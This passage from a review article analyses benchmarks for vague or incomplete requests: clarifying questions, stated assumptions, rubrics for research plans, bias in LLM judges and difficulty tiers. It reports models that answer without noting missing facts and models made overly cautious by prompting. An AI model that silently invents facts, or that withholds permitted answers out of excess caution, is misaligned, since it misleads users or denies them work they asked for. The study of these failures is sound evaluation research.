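| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Tongyi | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | | | |
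| DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Tongyi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Removing scope or blurring terms lowered scores significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and removing preferences did so in four. The paper advises users to focus on scope and terminology. This is reasonable, but ResearchQA had only 27 queries with preferences to remove, and a rubric that checks facts will hardly penalize an answer for ignoring a requested format.

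The last column, for fully underspecified queries, does not show how the three kinds of gap add up. The paper defines a fully underspecified query as one with all the applicable changes made together. ResearchQA's 499 such queries have only 539 single-change versions among them, or about 1.1 each, so making the changes together should have lowered scores little more than making one. Yet DR Tulu's score fell to 0.29, about half its score with generic terms, probably because the rewriting prompt for this version instructed GPT-5.4 mini to remove "all the important details". The column therefore shows what happens when little of the question is left.

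Wen and colleagues also conclude that stronger research agents are more sensitive to missing details, because higher scorers generally lost more points. On ScholarQA-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on full queries and lost the least (0.15), while Tongyi had the lowest score and lost the most (0.23). On ResearchQA, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original score.

### Well-supported answers to another question

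The team measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, for two agents on two benchmarks. With fully underspecified queries, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. The team concludes that missing details do not cause more hallucination. But the measure ignores claims without a citation, so the safer conclusion is that the citations were about as reliable as before. Checking them would not show a reader that the report had answered a different question.

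The agents' searches did change when queries lost details. The share of search words that came from the user fell, and the share from the model's prior knowledge usually rose. To find each word's source, the researchers checked the user's query, then earlier searches, then the documents already retrieved. They attributed words found in none of these to prior knowledge.

Part of that shift comes from how the measure is defined. Suppose an agent searches for "Duddingtonia flagrans trap temperature". If the user named the fungus, its name counts as coming from the user. If the user wrote "a fungus" and the agent guessed the species correctly, the same search counts as relying more on prior knowledge.

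Other measures give better evidence that the agents lost direction. With fully underspecified queries, all three switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less often. They also found more new documents, but none took more of its next search terms from those documents, and two took fewer. The agents searched more widely without using what they found to work out what the user might have meant.

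### Why stated assumptions scored worse

GPT-5.4 mini labelled each response as Ask (a clarifying question instead of an answer), Assume (a stated assumption, then an answer) or Unaware (no sign of noticing a problem). Its labels agreed closely with human labels on about 192 responses (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the share of responses with each label for fully underspecified queries.

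| Benchmark and agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResearchQA** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| **ScholarQA-Bench** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
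| Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so asking them probably lowered GPT-5.4's scores. If the responses in which it asked a question scored zero on ResearchQA, its other responses to fully underspecified queries averaged 0.26, compared with 0.22 for all its responses to those queries.

The published shares cover only altered queries, so the high Assume rates on DeepResearch Bench are hard to interpret. DR Tulu stated an assumption there in 38% of cases even when only a preference was missing. It may state assumptions in long reports whether or not anything is missing, and applying the same labels to responses to the full queries would show whether it does.

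Answers that stated their assumptions (Assume) lost more quality than Unaware answers in three of the four conditions, which were no preferences, no scope, generic terms and fully underspecified. This comparison pools all the agents and benchmarks, but the mix of benchmarks doesn't explain the result. Agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench, where losses were fairly small. If the loss on a fully underspecified query depended only on the agent and the benchmark, Assume answers would have lost about 0.29 on average and Unaware answers about 0.35.

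Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the worst gaps and that the ones they miss are mild enough to guess. The Ask rates fit this. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of cases when scope was missing, 9.5% when terms were generic and 18.1% when the query was fully underspecified. The Assume rates fit less well. On ResearchQA, two of the three agents stated assumptions more than twice as often for generic terms as for missing scope, and GPT-5.4 did so just under twice as often, but the difference in damage between the two kinds of gap was much smaller. A reader can see that "a fungus" is vague, but nothing in the query shows that a date is missing, so how visible a gap is probably matters as well as how serious it is.

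The rubric gives no credit for stating an assumption, but this can't fully explain why Assume answers score lower than Unaware ones, because on its own it would make the two score the same. Something else must also lower the Assume scores, such as a grader's dislike of hedged wording or the space these answers spend on other readings. When DR Tulu was given a question containing the phrase "a fungus", it discussed both fungi that trap worms and structures inside mushrooms, and its score fell by two thirds.

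Suppose a question has two readings and a report has room for ten rubric points. A report that covers only one reading earns ten points if it picks the right one and none otherwise, so it averages 10*p* points, where *p* is the probability of picking correctly. A report that divides its space equally earns five either way. Covering only one reading therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above 0.5, even though many users would rather get half of what they needed and a clear explanation than take a small risk of getting nothing useful.

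Two simple experiments would help separate these explanations. Deleting the stated assumption from a report and grading the report again would show whether the statement itself affects the score. Comparing an agent that stated an assumption with one that didn't, on the same altered query, would hold the severity of the gap constant. Until someone runs these experiments, the result is weak evidence against telling users what a report assumes.

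### Recognising ambiguity when told to look for it

An agent classed as Unaware may still be able to recognize that details are missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film. The table shows results for four of the models, working without retrieved documents.

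| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |

The models almost never asked for clarification, and the table suggests they were also poor at identifying which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled most questions ambiguous, including more than half of the clear ones, so if it had asked each time, it would have interrupted most users whose questions were clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the ten models, but its accuracies on ambiguous and clear questions averaged only 62%, and random guessing would give 50%.

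The study also counted an answer that covers several readings as an ordinary answer. A model that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would have handled the ambiguity well, but the results would not have shown it. Underspec-DR adapted its classes from this study and improved on them by adding Assume.

### Search agents that can ask (DiscoBench)

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a simulated user for clarification. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, came out in June 2026 and has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with short answers that a grader can check. Each question is a chain of steps, one to three of which are ambiguous, and the benchmark has 463 ambiguous steps in total. One question refers to a city north of 40° latitude that has a three-character Chinese name and whose beer festival is on a "top three" list. Munich fits if the list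 covers the world, and Harbin fits if it covers China. If the agent asks about this, the simulated user says that people call the city the "Ice City", a nickname for Harbin.

In the other ambiguous steps, a description fits several people or things, several versions or dates are possible, or the question contains a factual error. Agents noticed the factual errors most easily because search results contradicted them.

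| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with a reminder about ambiguity | Accuracy on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | – |

The standard instructions already tell agents to ask if searching doesn't identify a unique answer. The first column is meant to show what agents do unprompted, so it probably shows them asking more than they would in ordinary use. Even so, Doubao averaged only 0.84 questions per task.

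Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the ambiguous steps. Those that guessed after at most three searches passed 56.5%, and those that guessed after more searches passed 51.9%. Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching often does worse than guessing directly. But the agents chose when to search and may have searched longer on harder steps, so the extra searches may not have caused the lower pass rate.

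A 56.5% success rate also means that many of the gaps were easy to guess. The team had checked whether a model could solve each question without asking, but kept the solvable ones unless they had another fault. DiscoBench calls a question easy, medium or hard if it has one, two or three ambiguous steps. An agent with a 56.5% chance of guessing each step correctly would get through two steps 32% of the time and three steps 18% of the time. Lower scores on hard questions therefore don't show that any single gap in them is harder to notice.

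An earlier benchmark, *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), made guessing much less rewarding. It described an obscure target using only features shared with a more famous alternative, so the obvious guess was wrong. The best of 17 models scored 13.7% when it could ask questions and 71.5% when it had the missing context from the start. Forcing a model to ask before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%.

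### Asking a user who knows only the full version

Long reports are harder to test in this way because the simulated user must know what the report should contain. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shortened the 100 queries in DeepResearch Bench and let agents ask questions up to five times. The simulated user answered from a finished report, and the score measured how closely the agent's report resembled it. Asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100. Scores rose for 74.4% of the reports and fell for 19.9%, though some would have changed in a second run even without questions.

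Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the finished report is only one reasonable outcome. The user's answers came from the same document as the marking standard, so the gain shows that agents can move a report towards a known target, but not that a real user would have been equally pleased with the original.

Limiting the simulated user to the full query can also make a sensible question look useless. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 518 queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu, made them vaguer, and let a model ask clarifying questions before an agent searched. The simulated user had to answer "unknown" to anything the full query didn't state. It gave that answer to 60% to 70% of first questions, and to at least three quarters of those that asked only about the user's region. A real user would usually know their region even if they left it out of the query.

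The score measures how many facts from the full query's answer the agent recovered. Asking one question raised it from 19.4 to between 22.5 and 26.5 out of 100, but the size of the gain depended on the judge. When GPT-5.2 asked the question, the gain was 7.0 points under the main judge, Baidu's own ERNIE model, but only 2.1 under a GPT judge and 2.4 under a Claude judge.

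## Plans that state their own uncertainty (research-plan rubrics)

A research plan describes work that nobody has done yet, so readers can't check it against cited studies as they can a research report. Two quite different plans for the same question may also both be sound. People who ask for a plan leave most of it open because they want the planner to choose the methods and comparisons. Benchmarks for research plans therefore use rubrics with many criteria that the request never states, and their designers have to decide how to mark a plan that lists its own assumptions.

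### Turning published papers into rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions and grading criteria from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three new ideas from each paper and wrote a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution for each idea. The goal describes the situation the original researchers faced, including their constraints and main uncertainties. The criteria are supposed to cover only features that any valid plan must have. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best set for each paper.

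One goal is to build an automated system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The table paraphrases five of the ten criteria for this goal.

| Criterion | Stated in the goal |
|---|---|
| The system needs no manual work | Yes |
| It keeps the documentation up to date as tools change | Yes |
| It learns about the tools by trial and error | No |
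| It tries out a wide range of uses | No |
| It decides when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation | No |

About half of the ten criteria repeat the goal, and the rest are hidden requirements. The last criterion in the table doesn't seem necessary for every valid plan. A plan that stopped once models no longer got better at using the tools might work just as well, but a strict grader would mark it down.

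The grader also applies seven general guidelines. A plan should meet all the criteria, be specific, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, use time and money efficiently, raise no ethical problems and be consistent. For each of the ten criteria, the grader lists any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates. The criterion counts as met only if that list is empty, and the score is the share of criteria met. A plan that covers eight criteria, but two of them too vaguely, scores 60%.

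None of the seven guidelines covers whether a plan states what its author does not know. Some of them come from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations. HealthBench has a separate theme for seeking missing context, but the seven guidelines do not include it. Stating an assumption could therefore raise or lower a plan's score. The reason given for the assumption might satisfy the guideline on justifying choices, while a sentence such as "we will use either method, depending on the data" might violate the guideline on being specific.

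Goel and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, and had machine-learning experts spend 225 hours comparing its plans from before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the goal-specific criteria. If that approval rate applied evenly, a typical rubric would contain one or two criteria that the experts did not accept.

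The 70% result is good evidence that training on these rubrics improves plans, at least as written. It shows little about whether grades under the rubrics are fair to unusual but valid plans, because the experts compared two versions of the same model.

Training also made the plans longer. A longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion, and LLM judges tend to favour length, so the researchers capped the final plan's length. Such a cap also discourages blanket hedging, since a long list of caveats leaves less room for the rest of the plan.

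### How closely a rubric should follow the request

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, built yes/no questions from 200 machine-learning papers and tried to make each question hold for any reasonable plan. One research idea is to measure how useful a model's answers are after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules. One question for this idea is whether the plan cites a particular paper "or similar work". Another is whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness, with one measure given only as an example. GPT-5 passed that question with a measure of its own.

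GPT-5's plan failed a question about whether it would study how the loss of usefulness varies with task difficulty, which the idea never mentions. Phrases such as "or similar work" help a planner who reaches the same goal by another method, but not one who chose to study something else.

By contrast, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, tried to keep stated requirements out of the rubric. They argue that if a criterion repeats the question, a model can earn credit by paraphrasing. They wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and based the criteria on its methods and experiments. In their dataset, 3.7% of the criteria can be inferred from the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets.

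Almost every criterion in *PaperGym* is therefore a hidden requirement. GPT-5.1 scored 61.7 out of 100 on Goel and colleagues' machine-learning questions but 36.6 on *PaperGym*'s questions about methods, when the same judge graded both. The questions differ in other ways too, so hidden requirements may explain only part of the gap.

Whether a hidden criterion is fair depends on why the original researchers made the choice it describes. Any competent planner will include a control group in a drug trial that needs one, but nobody could infer that the researchers used a particular dataset because a colleague had it. A rubric designer could identify the fair criteria by giving several experts the research question without the paper and keeping the criteria that most of their plans meet. Aggarwal and Hu's judges applied a similar standard to software tests.

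### Requiring action on a problem (KWBench)

A plan can mention a problem and then ignore it. In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) tried to prevent such plans from earning credit. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 223 workplace tasks. Maloo based 185 of them on real incidents and adapted the rest from other benchmarks, including HealthBench and Goel and colleagues' research goals. One of the rules for writing its criteria is "Test action, not acknowledgment," which means a criterion should test whether an answer proposes a way to reduce a risk, not whether it predicts the risk.

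In one task, a sales manager celebrates closing an $85,000 deal with a financial company. The contact list has six people, all users or technical staff, and nobody from purchasing, legal or security. To pass, an answer has to point out who is missing, explain why their approval matters and warn against counting the sale as closed. A general remark that deals can fall through would get no credit.

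Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × *g* + 0.25 × *i*,

where *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. An answer that passes all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.78.

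Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. An ordinary average would have given those answers substantial credit for their polish, even though they addressed the wrong problem.

The rule also means that a single grading error can reduce a good answer's score to zero. If the judge wrongly failed one in 20 mandatory criteria that an answer had met, an answer that met all five would score zero 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Maloo used a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and had no human scores for comparison, so the real error rate is unknown.

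KWBench's criteria do not always test whether a model acts on a problem. The guidelines require only 40% of criteria to concern solutions, and a model can meet some of the mandatory ones just by identifying a problem. Other criteria can be met by only one decision. In one task, a company with six months of money left must choose between layoffs and a 40% pay cut for everyone. The best staff may leave if their pay falls, and only an answer that chooses layoffs can pass. A model that chose the pay cut, named this risk and set aside money to keep key people would score zero, even though it had acted on the problem.

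KWBench also puts every fact the model needs in the prompt or the attached files. It tests whether a model recognizes what those facts imply, not how it handles a fact that only the user knows.

### Requiring the missing fact by name (InsufficiencyBench)

Legal questions often lack facts of that second kind. *InsufficiencyBench* (August 2026) has 58 complete questions about US law and 144 versions that lack a fact on which the outcome depends. Practising attorneys annotated them. A model should recognise that something is missing, name it and avoid concluding prematurely.

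*Thomson* (2026), a paper about the continued training of large models, describes a similar test. In one of its questions, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the user does not say which state they are in or who owns the goat. A good answer points out that both facts are missing before it says who is liable.

Both tests score the list of missing facts with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

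F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

Precision here is the share of the facts a model lists as missing that are actually missing, and recall is the share of the missing facts that it lists. Weighting recall more heavily makes sense in law, where overlooking a decisive fact usually does more harm than asking about an irrelevant one. But it also lets long lists score well. Suppose a model responds to the goat question with ten possible gaps, including both real ones. Its precision is 20% and its recall is 100%, so its F2 is 0.56. A model that names only the ownership of the goat gets the same F2, with 100% precision and 50% recall.

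None of the ten frontier models tested on *InsufficiencyBench* scored above 0.46. Their median recall was 0.44, and a model with that recall could not score above 0.50 even if every gap it named were real. Overlooked facts alone can therefore explain the low scores.

Some models hedged on everything, and others invented the missing facts and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

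*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil cases, found similar behaviour when it gave three models consultations that lacked essential details. The models told the user about the missing details in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34.4% to 41.3% they simply predicted the verdict, and in 19.7% to 32.0% they gave generic advice without explaining how the missing details mattered. A lenient grader might count some of that generic advice as caution.

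Prompting can make models too cautious. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 15% on cases that lacked the facts for a decision. More elaborate prompts helped with those cases but led models to withhold decisions in clear ones. Having a model list the missing facts before it decided worked better and brought overall accuracy to 89%.

Requiring a plan to withhold every conclusion when a fact is missing would be too strict. A lawyer who does not know which state's law applies can often say what follows under each of two rules, and a planner can do the same when the budget or deadline is missing. The planner should avoid giving a single unconditional answer that depends on a fact nobody has supplied.

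### How graders treat hedged answers

A rubric that rewards stated uncertainty also needs a grader that does not penalize that uncertainty for other reasons. The best-known test of this is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. One part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer for the judge. The other has 823 pairs of responses to instructions, with one correct response in each pair.

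The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers to the factual questions.

| Judge | No hedge | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. GPT-4o's bias also depended on the task. When it chose between two responses and only the correct one was hedged, its accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Expressions of confidence also lowered acceptance, but usually by less.

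In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B chose a stronger GPT model's responses over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%.

Nine people graded 100 of the factual answers, with three people per version (plain, hedged and confident). Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. This suggests people ignore hedges when they have a reference answer to check against. Overall accuracy could hide a small bias, though, since a harsher grader rejects more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The result also may not hold for experts who have no reference answer and must decide which of two plans they trust more.

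EMBER's hedges, such as "I'm not sure", also don't specify what might be wrong. A judge could penalize these but accept "this assumes 20 people", which gives the reader something to check. The judges are older models, so the percentages should not be applied to the models that designers use as judges in late 2026.

LLM judges can also be too generous. Huang and colleagues compared five judges, including GPT-5, with human graders on 30 research plans. All five more often credited a plan for something it lacked than failed it for something it contained. About 14% of the "yes" verdicts from o4-mini, the judge they chose, were wrong. LLM judges may therefore mark down a hedge when checking whether an answer is correct, but give full credit for a passing remark when working through a checklist.

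A designer can measure both biases before relying on a judge by having it score three versions of the same plan, one with an unstated assumption, one with the assumption stated and one with a generic caveat. The scores should differ only where the rubric requires it. Wen and colleagues' result on stated assumptions needs the same check.

### Assumption notes on right and wrong answers

Models state assumptions in good answers as well as bad ones, which would be a problem even for a perfectly neutral grader. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, gave an agent 50 written briefs for mechanical parts and had it turn each one into an exact specification of the part's size, supports and loads. A separate program then worked out where to put material to make the part as stiff as possible.

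In one condition, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol could not ask questions and had to assume any missing details. It handed over 47 specifications, six of which were wrong. All six passed the automatic checks, which look for faults such as a part that is free to move. The agent could also write notes, and the table shows how many mentioned an assumption.

| | Wrong specification | Right specification |
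|---|---|---|
| Notes mention an assumption | 5 | 19 |
| Notes mention none | 1 | 22 |

Of the 24 specifications with a note about an assumption, 5 were wrong (21%), compared with 1 of the 23 without a note (4%). The notes look useful to an engineer as a warning of possible error, but there were only six errors. If the 24 notes had been assigned at random, at least five of the six wrong specifications would have had one about 10% of the time. A rubric that gave a point for any stated assumption would have given it to five of the six wrong specifications and fewer than half of the right ones.

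Requiring the agent to tag the source of each value made its labels more systematic but no more useful. It marked an assumption in all eight of its wrong specifications, but also in most of the right ones.

Letting the agent ask questions helped more. It then got all 50 briefs right, but it asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs the researchers considered complete. When it could ask only about values it had tagged as assumed, it asked six questions and got 47 briefs right. In the three it got wrong, it had tagged values as assumed but did not ask about them. Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the disputed answers themselves, and the simulated user had the correct facts, so real engineers would probably see smaller gains.

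The wrong specifications also varied greatly in the harm they would do. One led to a part that deformed 164% more under its load than the intended design. Another left almost nothing to carry the load to the supports. Three others mainly increased material use by 3% to 10%. An engineer who read only the note "support position assumed" would not know which of these to expect.

### Four workshop plans under three rubrics

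The office manager's request without a headcount shows what a rubric would have to check. The manager wants a two-day workshop at a mid-priced hotel for at most £3,000, and the hidden headcount is 24. If a suitable hotel charges £60 per person per day, or £120 for both days, the budget covers at most 25 people.

Four models respond.

- **Lucky silent guess:** The plan is for 24 people, in a room that seats 24, and does not mention that the number is a guess.
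- **Unlucky silent guess:** The plan is for 20 people, in a room that seats 20, and does not mention that the number is a guess.
- **Stated assumption with a fallback:** The plan is for 20 people, in a room that seats 30. It says that the manager gave no headcount and that 20 is a reasonable default because the budget covers at most 25. For 26 to 33 people, it names a plainer hotel at £45 a day. It asks the manager to confirm the number before paying a deposit.
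- **Blanket hedging:** The plan is for 20 people, in a room that seats 20. It ends by saying that numbers, prices, travel times, dietary needs and availability may vary and that the manager should check all details.

The first rubric gives one point if the plan is for 24 people. The second gives one point for any caveat. The third gives one point each for naming the most important gap, justifying the default, and planning for the case where the default is wrong.

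| Plan | Hidden value required | Any caveat credited | Gap named, justified and planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky silent guess | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Unlucky silent guess | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Stated assumption with a fallback | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Blanket hedging | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

The hidden-value rubric fails the only plan that would work for a range of group sizes. Subtracting a point for a wrong number would not help, because a plan that states its assumption would lose the same point as one that just guesses wrong. The caveat rubric cannot distinguish the careful plan from the one that tells the manager to check everything. The third rubric can, because the check-everything plan only lists "numbers" among five things that may vary, without stating that the headcount determines the room and the cost.

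The third rubric should not determine the whole mark, because it gives zero both to a plan that suits the manager perfectly and to one that leaves four people without a seat. Suppose the designer adds five practical criteria: a room for 24, enough food for 24, a total within budget, the right city and dates, and a workable agenda. The plan with the fallback meets all five, because its room is large enough and its price per head comes to £2,880 for 24 people, so it scores 8 of 8. The lucky guess scores 5, and the other two plans score 3 because they fail on the room and the food.

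Luck still accounts for the difference between 5 and 3. The designer can reduce its effect by marking each plan against several possible headcounts, such as 12, 18, 24 and 30. A plan for 24 that doesn't state its uncertainty fits one of the four exactly. The plan with the fallback covers all four, provided the grader applies the part of the plan that matches each number.

Considering several possible headcounts also helps to decide which gaps deserve points. A gap is decisive if different plausible answers call for different plans. Groups of 12 and 30 need different rooms and perhaps different hotels, so the headcount is decisive. The colour of the name badges is not decisive, so a plan can choose one without comment.

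A model trained on the third rubric might learn to write a justification and a fallback for every detail. The designer can limit this by crediting only the first two gaps that a plan names, and by including the full version of the request, in which the manager says that 24 people are coming. A plan for that version should lose a point if it still discusses other headcounts.

The same three criteria apply to a research plan. Suppose a clinic asks for a trial of whether text reminders improve attendance but does not say how many patients it has. If 70% of patients attend now and the clinic hopes for 80%, the trial needs about 290 patients in each of two groups, by a standard calculation. A good plan would state the assumption that the clinic has at least 580 patients, explain where that number comes from, and propose adding a second clinic if there are fewer.

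Whether reminders work is a different kind of uncertainty, because the clinic couldn't answer that question if the model asked. The plan needs a rule for it too, such as what the clinic should do if attendance rises by only two percentage points. A rubric should score that rule separately. Otherwise a model could earn the points for handling a gap in the request just by saying that research results are uncertain.

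## Setting easy, medium and hard tiers without rewarding guesses

After altering the prompts and choosing a way to score the answers, a designer still has to sort the prompts into tiers. The four usual methods are counting the details removed, assigning levels in advance, collecting ratings from people or models, and running models to see how often they fail. Failure rates are the best guide to which prompts are hard for models, but they don't show why a prompt is hard, and a lucky guess can count as a success.

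### Counting details and assigning levels

Counting the gaps in a request is quick and needs no trial runs, but it treats all gaps alike. Suppose a workshop request omits the year and the currency, and a model fills in each correctly 95% of the time, so it gets both right in about 90% of attempts. Another request omits only the client code that the hotel's booking form requires, which nobody could guess. A designer who counted gaps would put the first request in the harder tier. Extra gaps can also make it easier to notice that something is wrong, as they did in ConInstruct.

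An author who assigns levels in advance can allow for such differences, but the order of the levels is only a prediction. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more often on requests with the vaguest intent than on those one level clearer.

### How well ratings predict failure

Human difficulty ratings match difficulty for models fairly well in school mathematics. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared the five human-assigned levels of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with difficulty estimated from models' answers. The median estimate generally rose with the level, with exceptions such as the lowest level in geometry. The match is worse elsewhere. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of the use of language models to grade students' short answers, found that the questions on which human graders disagreed were not reliably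 the ones that models graded badly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that human labels mainly reflect how hard people find a question, which may differ from how hard it is for current models.

Models' own predictions of difficulty can be almost useless. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10, then compared three difficulty labels with the average error rate of a pool of models. The table gives the Spearman correlation for questions on language understanding, where 1 means the label and the error rate put the questions in the same order and 0 means no relation.

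| Source of the difficulty label | Correlation with measured difficulty |
|---|---|
| The level requested when the model wrote the question | 0.021 |
| The model's rating of the finished question | 0.089 |
| How often the model's repeated answers differed from the answer key | 0.415 |

The last label did best because it comes from attempts at the question, so it is a small measurement of failure. Part of the 0.415 may also come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, the model's answers differ from it and every other model fails too.

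Larger models do not reliably predict difficulty better. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard students would find exam questions clustered at the easy end, and that the models agreed with each other more than with the real results. Models' internal activations do seem to contain relevant information that their estimates don't reflect. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained simple linear predictors on these activations. The best one correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings of competition problems. For grade-school problems, with difficulty estimated from other models' attempts, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets of problems differ, so this doesn't prove that human ratings are easier to predict.

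All this evidence comes from complete questions. Rating a gap adds another problem, because a model or person who has seen the missing value has to imagine not knowing it. In *LHAW*, the model that scored how guessable each detail was had been given the full prompt.

### Measuring failure

The simplest measurement is mean success per prompt. If a model attempts prompt *i* a total of *k* times, and *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt *j* succeeds and 0 when it fails,

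*p̂*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ₁ + *y*ᵢ₂ + … + *y*ᵢₖ) / *k*.

Tiers based on only a few attempts per prompt are unstable. Suppose the hard tier includes every prompt with an observed success rate below one third. A prompt that the model solves 40% of the time would end up in that tier by chance 34% of the time after five attempts, and still 16% of the time after 50.

More attempts also make the benchmark's overall score more precise, but only up to a point. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give the variance of the average score over *n* prompts as

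(μ − μ² − σ²) / (*nk*) + σ² / *n*,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' true success rates. With 100 prompts, a μ of 0.5 and a σ of 0.3, the standard error falls from 5.0 percentage points with one attempt per prompt to 3.3 with ten. It can't fall below 3.0 unless the designer adds prompts.

Repeated attempts can also expose faulty prompts. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 18 grade-school problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved in at most 10% of attempts while giving fairly consistent answers. Eight of them (44.4%) had a wrong answer key or more than one valid reading.

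When a model consistently fails an altered prompt, the reason may be that its default differs from the hidden answer. If the model plans for 20 people every time and the hidden headcount is 24, the prompt looks very hard, but it would look easy if the designer changed the hidden headcount to 20. A model whose plans range from 10 to 50 people has no such default, so its success rate depends much less on the number the designer chose.

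### Adding disagreement between models

Some designers combine the average result with how much models disagree:

*D* = (1 − μ) + λσ,

where μ is now the mean score of several models on one prompt, σ is the spread of their scores, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, used this formula with λ = 0.5 and 14 models to find hard questions about traditional Chinese medicine. They put the 400 questions with the highest *D* in each subtask into the hard tier, and the leading overall score fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on that tier. Some fall was inevitable, because the same models' failures had determined which questions went into the tier.

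Hua and colleagues call σ the variance, although the symbol usually means the standard deviation. For questions that models either pass or fail, using one instead of the other changes the ranking.

| Models that solve the prompt | *D* if σ is the standard deviation | *D* if σ is the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 14 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 2 of 14 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 7 of 14 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

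Adding the variance ranks prompts in the same order as failure alone. Adding the standard deviation ranks a prompt that one model solves above a prompt that none solves. This helps keep impossible prompts out of the top places, but if the solved prompt is missing information, the one success may have been a lucky guess.

### A scale that allows for the strength of the models

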